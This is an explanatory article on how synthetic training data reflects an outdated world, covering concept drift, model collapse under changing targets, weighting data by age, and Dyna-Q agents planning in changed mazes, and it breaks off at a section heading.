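# Training on Synthetic Data When the World Changes

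## What synthetic data is and how it goes out of date

Synthetic data is training data that a model or simulator generates, rather than data that people or instruments record from the world. Developers use it when real examples are scarce, private or expensive, and language-model developers now use it in large quantities. It usually describes the world as it was when the model or simulator was built. If the world has changed since, a model trained on the data may learn things that are no longer true.

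For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a language model whose training text included about 15 million short Python problems with solutions. The solutions came from gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, as June 2024. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that estimates cutoffs from answers to time-sensitive questions, puts the end of the model's reliable knowledge earlier, at September 2023. The 2026 model was therefore trained partly on code from a model whose knowledge ended about two years before.

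NVIDIA cleaned the examples by removing solutions that imported software the problem had not specified and parsing every remaining program to check that it was valid Python. Neither step checks whether an example is out of date. That probably matters little here, because NVIDIA built the problems from 91 programming concepts it extracted from a standard benchmark, and a function that sorts a list works in 2026 as it did in 2024. But 15 million questions about tax rates or cabinet ministers could have passed similar checks, and a fair number of the answers would be wrong by now.

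### Where the examples come from

A generator is whatever produces the synthetic data. It may be a statistical model fitted to past records, a simulator built from rules, or a language model that rewrites documents. Each takes in information about the present in a different way.

*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) formalises a common use of fitted generative models. For example, a hospital holds a source dataset S of patient records that it cannot share. It fits a generative model G to S, draws a synthetic dataset S′ from G(S), and gives S′ to a drug company. The synthetic data are valid for an analysis f if f(S′) is close to f(S). If the records date from 2019, a perfect score means that the synthetic data reflect 2019 accurately for that analysis, but the test cannot detect changes in hospital practice since then. To update the synthetic data,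 someone has to collect newer records and fit the model again. A language model that writes from memory has the same limitation, with its training corpus in place of S. gpt-oss-120b had this limitation when it received a programming problem and no document about the current state of anything.

A simulator needs few or no records. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) gives the example of Go, whose rules are enough to generate any number of games. It also describes a programmer who uses personal observation to decide how fast people can move in synthetic videos. A simulator stays as its builder left it until someone edits a rule or parameter to match the present. A builder can also write change into the rules. *CaDrift* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator made of linked cause-and-effect functions. The user can replace one of these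 functions at a chosen moment, so that the data before and after follow different laws.

Rewriting happens on the largest scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of synthetic text for one family of models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. Rewriting can also change a document's form. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes extracting factual statements from Wikipedia articles and then prompting a language model with each statement and its original context to write a quiz question. How current such synthetic data is depends on the source documents, so developers can update it by adding newer ones, as *It's All Training* (2026) shows. Its corpus of almost 80 billion tokens is entirely synthetic and derives mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, but the developers added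 130 documents on the models themselves, on recent events and on AI research later than their Wikipedia snapshot. Because the pipeline turns each passage into a hundred training examples, a small update can affect many examples, and so can an outdated sentence.

Rewritten text can also contain old information that the rewriting model learned in its training. For another of its datasets, NVIDIA had the generator add relevant knowledge and explanation to answers, and anything missing from the source examples has to come from the generator's training. NVIDIA also added 173 billion tokens of code from GitHub with a cutoff of 30 September 2025. Recorded material like this is fresh data if it is recent enough to describe the world as it is now.

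### What changes, and how fast

Write x for an input, y for the correct output, and P_t(x, y) for the probability of meeting that pair at time t. The process that produces the data is nonstationary if this distribution changes over time, that is, if P_s(x, y) ≠ P_t(x, y) for some earlier time s and later time t. A regime is a period during which it stays roughly the same. The distribution splits into two factors:

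P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) · P_t(y | x)

The factor P_t(x) gives the inputs that turn up at time t, and P_t(y | x) gives the correct output for each of them.

In covariate shift, only the inputs change. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal et al., 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on photographs from sunny days. In winter, its input images include snow, which was absent from the training data, but what counts as a car stays the same. In concept drift, the relation between input and output changes. In the paper's medical example, a patient who takes a drug for a long time may develop resistance, so that the same dose (x) produces a different effect (y). Both kinds of change can occur together. The terminology is not settled, and the paper notes that most definitions count any change in P_t(x, y) as concept drift.

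The narrower sense is the useful one for synthetic data, because the two changes spoil a dataset in different ways. If a million generated pictures of cars all show sunshine, the dataset is incomplete, but its labels are all correct. Patient records generated from before the resistance set in pair doses with effects that those doses no longer have. Adding a million more records from the same period doesn't correct this, and it may make the resulting model more confident in the wrong answer.

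Changes also differ in their timing. The survey *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives three examples from fraud detection. Change is sudden when a policy change sets off a spike of new tactics overnight, gradual when fraudsters adapt their techniques over months, and recurring when fraud surges around Black Friday each year and then subsides. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines the width of a change as its end time minus its start time, so a sudden change has zero width and a gradual one has positive width.

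How much of a synthetic dataset remains usable depends on the pace and pattern of change. A sudden change has a date that separates usable examples from suspect ones, but a gradual change does not. As Komorniczak (2026) explains in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, incoming data during a gradual change are a mixture of the old pattern and the new. A generator fitted halfway through will reproduce that mixture. When changes recur, an outdated generator can become accurate again. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) gives the example of public transport, which people use differently on weekdays and at weekends. A generator fitted to weekday journeys is wrong on Saturday but right again on Monday, so it would be a mistake to discard it on Saturday.

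### The argument, and where it can break

The worry about synthetic data in a changing world rests on three premises. Let s be the date of the generator's information and t the present date. The student is the model that trains on the generator's output.

1. The generator reflects a past distribution, P_s(x, y).
2. The world has since moved, so that P_t(x, y) differs from P_s(x, y) in a way that matters for the task.
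3. Training on the generator's output moves the student towards P_s(x, y).

If all of this holds, synthetic data fixes an old state of the world in place. None of it holds automatically.

Premise 1 fails if the generator has received current information by one of the routes above, through newer records, an edited rule or up-to-date documents. It also fails for a simulator that deliberately runs through many possible worlds, because it does not reproduce any particular past. In each case, one needs to know the date of the generator's information, which may be much older than the date on the dataset.

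Premise 2 fails where nothing relevant has changed, as with the rules of Go. It also fails where the world produces plenty of new material without contradicting the old. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) describes chains of small language models in which each generation learned from 30 percent fresh text and 70 percent text sampled from the previous generation. The fresh text came from abstracts of computational linguistics papers written between 2023 and 2026. In one condition the pool of abstracts stayed fixed, and in the other Le replaced it completely at every generation. Replacing the pool made little difference. In chains that restarted from the same pretrained model each time, it raised prediction error on rare words by 0.04 nats (a logarithmic unit of error), whereas the copying itself had opened a gap of roughly half a nat compared with models that saw only fresh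 text. In chains that passed their weights on, the error fell slightly. The copied text lacked new vocabulary, but hardly anything in it had become false.

Le provides the most direct evidence for premise 3 by testing facts that change. The experiment used an invented world of 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. Between generations, each person moved with a fixed probability, and the models again learned from a mixture of current statements and their predecessors' output. When nobody moved, the models lost many of the addresses (restarted chains with 30 percent fresh text recalled 19 percent, against 55 percent for models trained only on fresh text), but they never gave a former address. This loss is part of model collapse, in which models lose accuracy and variety as they train round after round on earlier models' output, and it does not require the world to change. When 40 percent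 of people moved between generations, restarted chains gave an outdated city for 8 percent of people and chains that passed their weights on did so for 21 percent, compared with at most 3 percent for models trained only on fresh text.

In the chains where each model inherited the previous one's weights, raising the fresh share of the text from 10 to 50 percent under the same rapid change increased accuracy from 9 to 46 percent, but the share of outdated answers stayed at about a fifth. The fresh text seems to have filled gaps more than it replaced old answers. The balance looks better with slower change. When 20 percent of people moved per generation, the weight-inheriting chain with half its text fresh still gave outdated answers for 12 percent of people, but it was right about 59 percent, compared with 52 percent for models trained only on fresh text. These models have 125 million parameters,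 which is tiny by current standards, and nothing else in the text supports or contradicts each fact, so the percentages should not be applied to large systems. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over.

Premise 3 can also fail in other ways. The student may learn a skill or format from the examples but little of their factual content. It may look up current sources when it answers. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to use a browsing tool partly so that they could fetch information from after their cutoff. Or the student's data may be older than the generator's. A model whose data ends in 2022 becomes more up to date when it trains on the output of a model whose data ends in 2024, even though 2024 is also in the past. So one has to establish both that the student has moved towards P_s(x, y) and where it would have stood without the synthetic data.

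### How an assumption gets into a dataset

So far, a generator's age has meant the age of its records, documents or rules. Its makers also rely on beliefs about the world, which are harder to date. Cofone and colleagues call these beliefs ground-truth assumptions, and their taxonomy, written for lawyers and policymakers, sorts synthetic data by the part the beliefs play. Transformed data are collected records that someone has altered, usually for privacy, while keeping selected statistical properties. Augmented data add invented records to collected ones so that the whole dataset better reflects reality. Simulated data rest almost entirely on background knowledge. Rewritten documents fall between these classes, since the facts may come from the document and the additions from the model.

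The running example is a system Amazon tried to build to rank job applicants. It learned from real résumés the company had received in previous years, most of them from men, and it marked applicants down for references that identified them as women. Cofone and colleagues ask what synthetic résumés would have done to help.

Transformation would not have improved the ranking. Amazon might have disguised the résumés to send them to outside reviewers, but the disguised set would have kept the original's imbalance. Augmentation, which would add generated résumés from women until the set was balanced, looks more promising. But someone would have to decide how many women the company had unfairly passed over, and whether the women who deserve an interview resemble the women or the men it hired before. Simulation would require describing a successful female employee from scratch. Someone would also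 have to ask whether the qualities that lead to success now would still do so in a more balanced workforce, which is a question about concept drift.

Suppose the company assumes that good female candidates resemble the women it has already hired. That assumption is in the script that generates the rows, not in any column of the finished dataset. Even if new résumés arrive every month, the script will keep supplementing them according to the old assumption, so premise 1 remains true of a dataset whose collected part is completely up to date. Cofone and colleagues warn of background assumptions that "fail to update as situations on the ground evolve and change", and they think the need for an update is easiest to overlook once the assumption has become part of a routine.

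The augmented set also looks better than the one it replaced. When there are few résumés from women, a model's judgments about women are noisy, which is at least a sign that they are unreliable. Adding several thousand generated résumés removes the noise but doesn't correct any error in the assumption. Cofone and colleagues therefore want disclosures about a dataset's origin to include the assumptions behind it. Dating each assumption would also help later users see which ones to check again.

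## A numerical example: following a moving quantity with generated samples

In the résumé case, several thousand generated rows would make a model's judgments look more reliable without correcting them. An invented example with one unknown number shows how much more reliable an estimate can look than it is.

A delivery company once timed 100 trips across a city. The times had a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the true average was 40 minutes. Roadworks then raised the average to 42, and nobody has timed a trip since the roadworks began. The company fits a normal distribution to the old times, generates 10,000 trips from it and trains a student model on them. The student is used only to estimate today's average trip time.

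From 10,000 trips with a standard deviation of about 10, the student calculates a standard error of 10/√10,000 = 0.1 minutes. Its actual error has three sources. The original 100 timings fix the old average only to within a standard error of 10/√100 = 1 minute. Sampling from the fitted distribution adds an error of 0.1. The roadworks add 2, and this last part is the staleness error. The squares add up, so the typical (root-mean-square) error is

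√(1 + 0.01 + 4) ≈ 2.24 minutes,

about 22 times the student's own figure. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the generated trips would contain today's average about 2 percent of the time. Even without the roadworks it would contain the true average only about 15 percent of the time, because the student treats 10,000 draws from a fitted curve as 10,000 timings.

Generating a million trips would shrink the middle term to almost nothing and leave the total at 2.24. A hundred times as many old timings would bring it down to 2.0, and adding more would not lower it further. Far fewer fresh timings are needed to reach the same accuracy. Twenty of them have a standard error of 10/√20 ≈ 2.24, the same as the typical error of the whole synthetic dataset, and 25 have a standard error of 2.0, the same as the error with an unlimited supply of old timings.

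Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Correct Distribution Drift in Temporal Graph Generation?*, measured an error floor of this kind in models that generate temporal graphs, which are networks whose links appear and disappear. The models trained on one period of a network's history and had to reproduce the next. The lowest error they could reach in the later period was between 2.2 and 34.3 times as high as in the training period. Across seven conditions, varying the sampling budget by a factor of 50 changed the later error by at most 6 percent.

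### The data processing inequality

A basic result of information theory, the data processing inequality, explains why generating more trips could not help. Write θ for today's average, D for the old timings and S for the generated trips. If the generator used D and random numbers and nothing else, then

I(θ; S) ≤ I(θ; D),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words, output made only from old data contains no more information about the present than the old data did. The old timings do contain some, since today's average is probably not far from the old one, but no amount of processing adds to it. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) compares sampling from a trained generator to enlarging a photograph, which produces more pixels and no more resolution. Nor do the random numbers contribute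 anything. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that internal randomness can change what a training procedure explores, but it is uninformative about the source unless something links the two.

S can also contain far less information than D. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) describes the extreme case of a generator that draws from the same standard normal distribution whatever data it receives. The paper also notes that a user who doesn't know how many real subjects went into a synthetic dataset cannot tell how much the dataset is worth. The 10,000 delivery trips would look much the same whether the company had fitted its curve to 1,000 timings or to 30.

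The inequality limits how much information the samples contain, but a student may still make better use of that information in generated form. According to *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, any benefit from adding samples to the data that produced them must come from bias, which the generator introduces by smoothing noisy data, much as a statistician might shrink an erratic estimate towards a more plausible value. Smoothing can reduce the error that comes from having few timings, but it can't add information about the roadworks.

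Getting past the limit requires an input from outside D that depends on the present. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* lists external signals, verifiers, fixed references and environments as possible sources. In the delivery example, the input could be just a notice from the city that the roadworks add two minutes to a trip. If the company adds two minutes to every generated time, the typical error falls to about 1.0. Without the notice, reaching that error would take 99 fresh timings.

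A rule that still holds can also help. Suppose the company knows that a rush-hour trip takes one and a half times as long as the same trip at noon, with or without roadworks. It can then time a few noon trips and generate current rush-hour data without timing any trips at rush hour. Generating data from the rules of Go requires no new measurements at all.

The third solution is an outside check on the generated samples. A dispatcher who drove the route this week and throws out generated trips that look too short adds a little information with every rejection. But the check has to test for what changed. NVIDIA's check for valid Python also came from outside, but it tested only syntax.

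### When the average keeps moving

When developers retrain a model, they often use the previous version to generate some of the training data. Suppose the true average moves by d in the same direction each round, and a fraction a of each round's data is fresh. The remaining 1 − a comes from the model fitted in the previous round. To isolate the effect of stale data, assume the datasets are so large that sampling noise doesn't matter.

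Take first the case in which each round's data replace the last. The student's new estimate is a weighted average of the true value now, μ, and the previous estimate:

m_new = a·μ + (1 − a)·m_old

Let L be the lag, the distance between the true average and the estimate. Between rounds the true average moves away by d, and then the fresh data close a fraction a of the gap:

L_new = (1 − a)(L_old + d)

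The lag stops growing when L_new equals L_old. Solving L = (1 − a)(L + d) gives

L = (1 − a)d/a.

The student stays one round's movement, d, behind when half the data is fresh, and 9d behind when a tenth is fresh. If the average trip lengthens by 2 minutes a round, the student with a tenth fresh data stays 18 minutes behind. Each round's 10,000 trips would include 1,000 fresh ones, and averaging only those would have given the current average to within about 0.3 minutes.

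The formula is easier to interpret as an average age. The estimate gives weight a to the current round's observations, a(1 − a) to the previous round's, a(1 − a)² to those from two rounds back, and so on, so their weighted average age is (1 − a)/a rounds. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) finds the same weights when the true data doesn't change. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and in practice they stop slightly early, leaving a little noise behind. After many rounds of retraining, the model's output is a mixture of progressively blurrier copies of the true data, with these same weights. In the delivery example, the older copies are out of date instead of blurred.

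If the student starts with no lag, its lag after t rounds is (1 − a)d multiplied by (1 − (1 − a)^t)/a. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025), an analysis of models that train on their own output, has the same factor in its bound on accumulated error and notes that this factor stays bounded as long as the share of real data doesn't become negligible.

The formula describes an average, which can be slightly out of date, but a person's address is either current or wrong. Le's chains of small language models did not follow the formula. When the chains passed on their weights, raising the share of fresh data fivefold hardly changed the share of outdated addresses, though it would have cut the lag of an average by a factor of nine.

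Now suppose the company keeps all its data, real and generated, and refits to the whole pool each round. At round t the pool contains t batches of equal size, the first of them entirely real. The generated part of the newest batch repeats the old estimate, so it leaves the pool's average where it was. Only the fresh part, a fraction a/t of the pool, moves it:

L_new = (1 − a/t)(L_old + d)

This lag never settles, because the fraction of the gap that fresh data close gets smaller every round. Suppose it grows by a constant amount c per round, so that L is roughly ct. In each round the movement adds d, and the fresh data remove a/t of ct, which is ac. Hence c = d − ac, or c = d/(1 + a), and

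L ≈ dt/(1 + a).

The lag grows without limit, whatever the fresh share.

| Fresh share of each round's data | Steady lag if each round replaces the last | Lag after 100 rounds if all data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9d | about 90d |
| 0.5 | d | about 66d |
| 1 | 0 | about 50d |

The bottom row uses no synthetic data. An average over 100 rounds of real observations describes the world as it was about 50 rounds ago, so much of the lag in the right-hand column comes from keeping old data. The generated samples increase the lag by adding more copies of the old estimate.

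### Why research on model collapse favours keeping everything

In the table, keeping all the data is the worse policy, even though it is the best-known remedy for model collapse. The research behind that remedy is sound, but nearly all of it assumes that the true distribution stays fixed.

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, explain collapse with essentially the delivery example without the roadworks. Each model estimates an average from the previous model's samples, which adds new sampling error to the error already accumulated. With 10,000 generated trips a round, the squared error would grow by 0.01 a round and take 100 rounds to double from 1 to 2, whereas with 100 trips it would double in a single round. If the sample size stays fixed, the estimated spread also shrinks towards zero over many rounds, so the samples become more alike. Generating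 more samples each round slows the damage, and if the number doubles every round, the squared error never exceeds twice its starting value.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing old training data with keeping it. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which served as the real data. In each round, they generated a new collection of the same size from the latest model and trained the next model from scratch, either on the new collection alone or on all the data so far. A GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters started with a loss (prediction error) of 1.82 on test stories. By the fourth round, the loss had risen to 2.39 when old data was replaced and fallen to 1.74 when it was kept. With replacement, the loss reached 2.91 by the tenth round.

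Keeping the old data also made the dataset larger, which might have explained the difference. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues had each model generate a dataset as large as the accumulated one, with no old data in it, and the loss still rose to 2.18 by round four. For models that generate pictures of faces, keeping the old data slowed the growth of error but did not stop it.

They also proved a result for linear regression. Let E be the error after the first round. After n rounds it is nE if each dataset replaces the last. If all data are kept, it is

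E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds about 1.65E. The batch added in round i makes up 1/i of the pool, so its noise shrinks by a factor of i, and its squared effect by i². These squared effects have a finite sum.

The same dilution is harmful when the target moves. By round 100, a new batch of observations makes up 1 percent of the pool, so current trip times are diluted as much as noise is. Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no real data after the first round and measured every model against the original distribution. Under those conditions, the old data keep the model near the right answer, but they would have kept it near an outdated answer if the distribution had changed.

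Other researchers add fresh data every round and still find that keeping everything is safe. The setting closest to the second lag formula is that of *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026), where real and generated samples from a normal distribution accumulate in one pool and the model cannot tell them apart. Each round adds to a sum the fresh share of its batch multiplied by that batch's share of the pool, and Turgeman and Tirer proved that the estimates converge to the truth exactly when this sum is infinite. With equal batches and a fixed fresh share a, the sum is roughly a(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, though very slowly, so any fixed share above zero is enough in the long run. The estimated average improves at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is generated. Beyond half, convergence becomes arbitrarily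 slow as the generated share rises.

Their recursion for the average is the one above with d = 0. When d is above zero, a correction that shrinks every round has to offset a constant movement of d. At a = 0.5, the fresh data remove about a third of d per round, and the other two thirds accumulate.

A world that changes once and then settles is an easier case, and theory covers a similar one. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) dropped the assumption of a normal distribution and proved that, with a fixed target and all data kept, error falls at least about as fast as t raised to the power −min(p, a), where p describes how fast the same method learns from clean data. They also showed that if the early real data are biased but later data improve, the models still converge to the truth, although convergence can be slower still if the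 real data improve slowly. If the real data never improve, the models converge to the biased distribution.

This kind of convergence can be very slow. Suppose the average trip time jumps once and then stays constant. When all data are kept, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to the pool's size raised to the power −a, where a is the fresh share of each round's data. If half of each round's data is fresh, the pool must quadruple to halve the gap. If a tenth is fresh, the pool must grow 1,024-fold. A company that replaced its data each round would halve the gap in about seven rounds, even with only a tenth fresh.

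Experiments with real models mostly test whether collapse occurs, and adding a small share of fresh real data often prevents it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. When they used no real text after the start, the model's output became repetitive and its predictions on test passages got worse. Its output stayed varied and its predictions kept improving when 10 percent of the text in each round was real. But the test passages came from the same fixed collection as the training text, so the experiment could not have detected a lag.

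Replacement has its own drawback when fresh data are scarce. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies training in which each round mixes fresh samples with the latest model's output and drops the rest. In the paper's measure, an error from m rounds ago shrinks by a factor of (1 − a)^(2m), where a is the fresh share, so old errors fade slowly when that share is small. In a simulation, the generated samples had visibly scattered after 20 rounds with 10 percent fresh data but stayed in place with 90 percent. A developer who replaces everything to keep up with changes in the world may therefore need a large supply of fresh data to keep the model stable.

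### Weighting data by age

The delivery company can keep the old data but give it less weight, rather than keeping it all at full weight or throwing it away. Suppose the company now times 20 trips during the roadworks. The old average and the new one each have a typical error of about 2.24 minutes, while the midpoint between them has an error of 1.58. If the company instead pools all 120 timings, the old ones get five sixths of the weight and the error is 1.90. Generating 10,000 trips from the 100 old timings in effect counts each of them 100 times, so if the company pools those generated trips with the 20 fresh timings, the fresh timings barely help and the error is 2.23.

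The midpoint is best here only because the two errors happen to be equal, and a real company wouldn't know how far the average had moved. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, estimate suitable weights from how much past periods differed from one another. Let β_k be the weight on data k periods old, with the weights adding up to one. Their main theorem states that the expected extra error in the next period is proportional to

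δ²(β) + Σ β_k² r_k.

The first term measures how far the weighted mixture of past distributions is from the next distribution. The second is sampling noise, and r_k is larger when period k supplied fewer observations. Putting most of the weight on recent data usually reduces the first term, but it increases the second because the estimate then uses fewer observations.

Several common practices are the best policy in special cases. If sampling noise dominates, it is best to pool all the data. If the shifts dominate, it is best either to rely mainly on the latest period or to let weights decline exponentially with age, depending on how successive shifts are related. Discarding everything beyond a certain age, as some robots do with old experience, is a cruder way to give old data less weight.

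The increase in variance from exponential weights is easy to calculate. Suppose each round brings 100 fresh timings and no generated ones, and each round's weight is 0.9 times that of the round after it. The estimate is then as precise as one from 19 equally weighted rounds, and it lags by 9d. If the factor is 0.5, the lag falls to d, but the estimate is only as precise as one from three rounds. Replacing a student's data each round with a mix that is one-tenth fresh produces the same 0.9 weights, so replacement implicitly weights data by age.

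Jeong and colleagues tested their method on American school yearbook portraits, using a model trained on pictures from before 1970 to classify people's gender in later ones. Adding their weights to ordinary training raised accuracy from 80.9 to 84.0 percent. Across eleven training methods, the weights improved accuracy for ten, though some of the gains were tiny, and slightly reduced it for the other. They also forecast the next day's stock-market volatility for 15 indices, refitting the model every week. The weights beat both equal pooling and using only the last ten weeks, but did about as well as plain exponential weighting. The theory assumes that change is the sum of many small, unpredictable shifts, so it doesn't cover a steady drift like the one in the lag formulas. The paper suggests models that combine both kinds of change as a possible extension.

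The same trade-off determines how much weight generated samples should get. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, consider a developer who must delete old records, for instance because of privacy law, and trains each round on new records plus samples from the last model. The samples retain some information from the deleted records. If the target is fixed and each round uses as many generated samples as new records, the best constant weight on the new records is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The squared error is then 38 percent lower than with the new records alone.

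If the target moves, the first lag formula gives a lag of 0.618d at that weight, which adds 0.382d² to the squared error. The generated samples reduce the variance by 0.382 times the squared standard error of one fresh batch. At this weight, they therefore help only if the average moves less per round than that standard error, which is 1 minute with 100 fresh timings a round. If the average moves by 2 minutes a round, the best weight on the fresh timings rises to about 0.88, and the generated trips lower the squared error by roughly 13 percent, compared with 38 percent when the average stays still.

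Weighting examples this way requires knowing how old each one is. A generated trip should have the age of the timings behind it, but its file will be dated the day someone ran the generator. A developer who uses the file date will give 10,000 copies of an old estimate the same weight as current observations. The method of He and colleagues also requires knowing which samples are real, and they point to watermarks and statistical detectors as ways to identify them. Turgeman and Tirer consider it unrealistic to separate real from generated samples exactly in text and images collected from the web.

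If the movement were perfectly steady, the company could also predict the change in a simple way, by calculating the lag and adding it back. Li and colleagues found that prediction could help little in their networks, where the drift had no trend and tended to reverse itself. A corrector given information that no real system would have removed 60 percent of the error. The best corrector that used only observations achieved 5.7 percent of that improvement, and extrapolating was "strictly worse than doing nothing clever".

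## Agents that practise in an outdated model of their surroundings

The delivery company could time new trips wherever it liked, but an agent that learns by trial and error observes only the places its own behaviour takes it to. Many of these reinforcement-learning agents also train on synthetic data. They learn a world model, which predicts how their surroundings respond to each action, and practise on its predictions because real actions are slow or expensive. If the surroundings change, the agent may be practising for conditions that no longer exist. This practice also influences where the agent goes, so it may never visit the places where it could notice the change.

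### How Dyna-Q works

The simplest agent of this kind is Dyna-Q, which Sutton presented in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990). It learns to cross a maze, a small grid of squares with some walled off, by moving up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the start. All other moves give no reward.

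Dyna-Q keeps two tables. The first holds a value Q(s, a) for each square s and move a, which estimates the reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. The second is the world model. It records what happened the last time the agent made each move from each square. Every step of the agent's life then goes as follows:

1. In square s, the agent makes the move a with the highest value. Many versions also make an occasional random move.
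2. It observes the reward r and the new square s′, and adjusts the value of the move it made: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].
3. It writes r and s′ into the world model's entry for (s, a), replacing the previous entry.
4. It picks at random a square it has visited and a move it has made there, looks up the result in the world model, and applies the update from step 2 as if the move had just happened. It does this k times.

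The bracket in step 2 is the gap between the old value and a better-informed one, and α (say, 0.1) sets what fraction of the gap each update closes. The discount γ makes distant rewards worth less. If γ is 0.95, a goal two moves away is worth 0.95 and a goal three moves away is worth about 0.90.

Step 4 is called planning, and the transitions it uses are synthetic data. The world model is the generator and the table of values is the student. k was 10 in Sutton's changing mazes, so ten of every eleven updates used synthetic data.

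Planning greatly reduces the number of real steps the agent needs to learn a route. When the agent first reaches the goal, step 2 raises only the value of the last move. Without planning, each later trip would extend the raised values back by one square. Planning passes the value back through the maze while the agent is still near the start. In an unchanging maze, a closely related system with 100 planning updates per real step had usually found the shortest route by its fourth trip.

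### A blocked path and a new shortcut

Sutton then changed the maze while the agent was using it. In the blocking experiment, a short route led past one end of a barrier. After 1,000 steps, he closed that route and opened a longer one. In results averaged over 50 runs, Dyna-Q agents stopped collecting rewards at first but reliably found the new route after about 800 steps.

When the gap in the barrier moves, the world model still predicts a way through at the old gap, and it predicts a wall at the new one if the agent ever tried to pass there. The agent soon corrects the first error, because the high values along the old route lead it straight to the old gap, where it fails to get through and overwrites the entry. The model then contains no route to the goal, so planning lowers the values behind the barrier towards zero. Once no move looks much better than any other, the agent wanders and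 eventually tries the new gap. Planning on synthetic data helps here because it lowers the values of squares that the agent has not revisited since the change.

This recovery depends on details of the agent's design. The related system from the unchanging maze stores its choice of moves separately from its values, and it collected almost no reward in the 2,000 steps after the old route closed.

In the shortcut experiment, only a long route was open for the first 3,000 steps. Sutton then opened a shorter one and left the long one unchanged. Dyna-Q never found the shortcut. Every move along the long route still had the result that the world model predicted, so the agent never observed an error. The model was wrong only about a stretch of wall that the agent had no reason to visit, and further planning confirmed the long route as the best one.

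Random moves are little help. If the agent makes a random move one step in ten, it moves in a given direction by chance about once in 40 steps and takes a particular four-move detour by chance about once in 2.6 million attempts.

The two mazes differ in the direction of the model's error. If the model predicts more reward than the world now offers, the agent goes to collect it and discovers the mistake. If the model predicts too little, the agent stays away, so the mistake can last indefinitely.

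About a tenth of the delivery company's data were fresh, and its estimate lagged behind the true average but followed it. The Dyna-Q agent has a similar fresh share, one real transition for every ten synthetic ones, but in the shortcut maze it never catches up, because all its fresh data come from the part of the maze that stayed the same. Where an agent collects fresh data can therefore matter more than how much it collects.

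### A bonus for actions not tried recently

A variant called Dyna-Q+ makes the agent go back and check. It counts the time steps τ since the agent last made each move from each square. When planning, it treats the move as if it brought a reward of

r + κ√τ,

where r is the reward in the world model and κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.001, a move that the agent has not tried for 10,000 steps earns an imagined bonus of 0.1, a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal. The reasoning is that the longer ago the agent tested an entry, the likelier it is that the entry has become wrong.

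Dyna-Q+ adds the bonus during planning, so it spreads back through the maze as other values do. A neglected stretch of wall at the far end can raise the value of the first move towards it, and the agent will then make the long series of moves needed to get there, which random exploration almost never does. Dyna-Q+ also plans with moves it has never made, assuming that they leave the agent where it is and bring no reward beyond the bonus. Of the three systems that Sutton tested, only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut.

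Most of these checks gain the agent nothing, because the walls it returns to are still there. Dyna-Q+ collected reward slightly more slowly than Dyna-Q before the shortcut opened, and it would eventually do worse in a maze that never changed. Sutton suggested adjusting the bonus to how changeable the environment is, which requires some prior idea of its changeability.

The difference between the two mazes also shows up in agents built on current language models, which keep their beliefs about the environment in text instead of a table. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that writes down rules about its surroundings and withdraws any that observations contradict. In their grid worlds, one of three keys opened a door for the first 20 episodes, and then, without warning, a different one did. Across three versions of the task, the agent solved 62, 78 and 83 percent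 of episodes before the switch and 95, 82 and 78 percent after it. A comparison system that used the same language model without learned rules solved about half the episodes in the easiest version and almost none in the others. But this is a blocking change, in which the old key stops working and the agent discovers the error the next time it uses that key.

Recognising a change is harder when the agent has to decide what to test. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had eight language models work out a hidden rule by querying cases they chose, and changed the rule partway through without telling them. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, scoring 67 percent on a scale where random choices score zero and perfect ones score 100. The average score was 6.2 points higher when the rule stayed the same. After the change, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one of its earlier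 queries on average and scored 10 out of 100 for identifying what had changed. Gemini repeated about 10 queries and scored 64. Rechecking was not enough on its own, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated 16 queries but scored 45.

### World models fitted to stored experience

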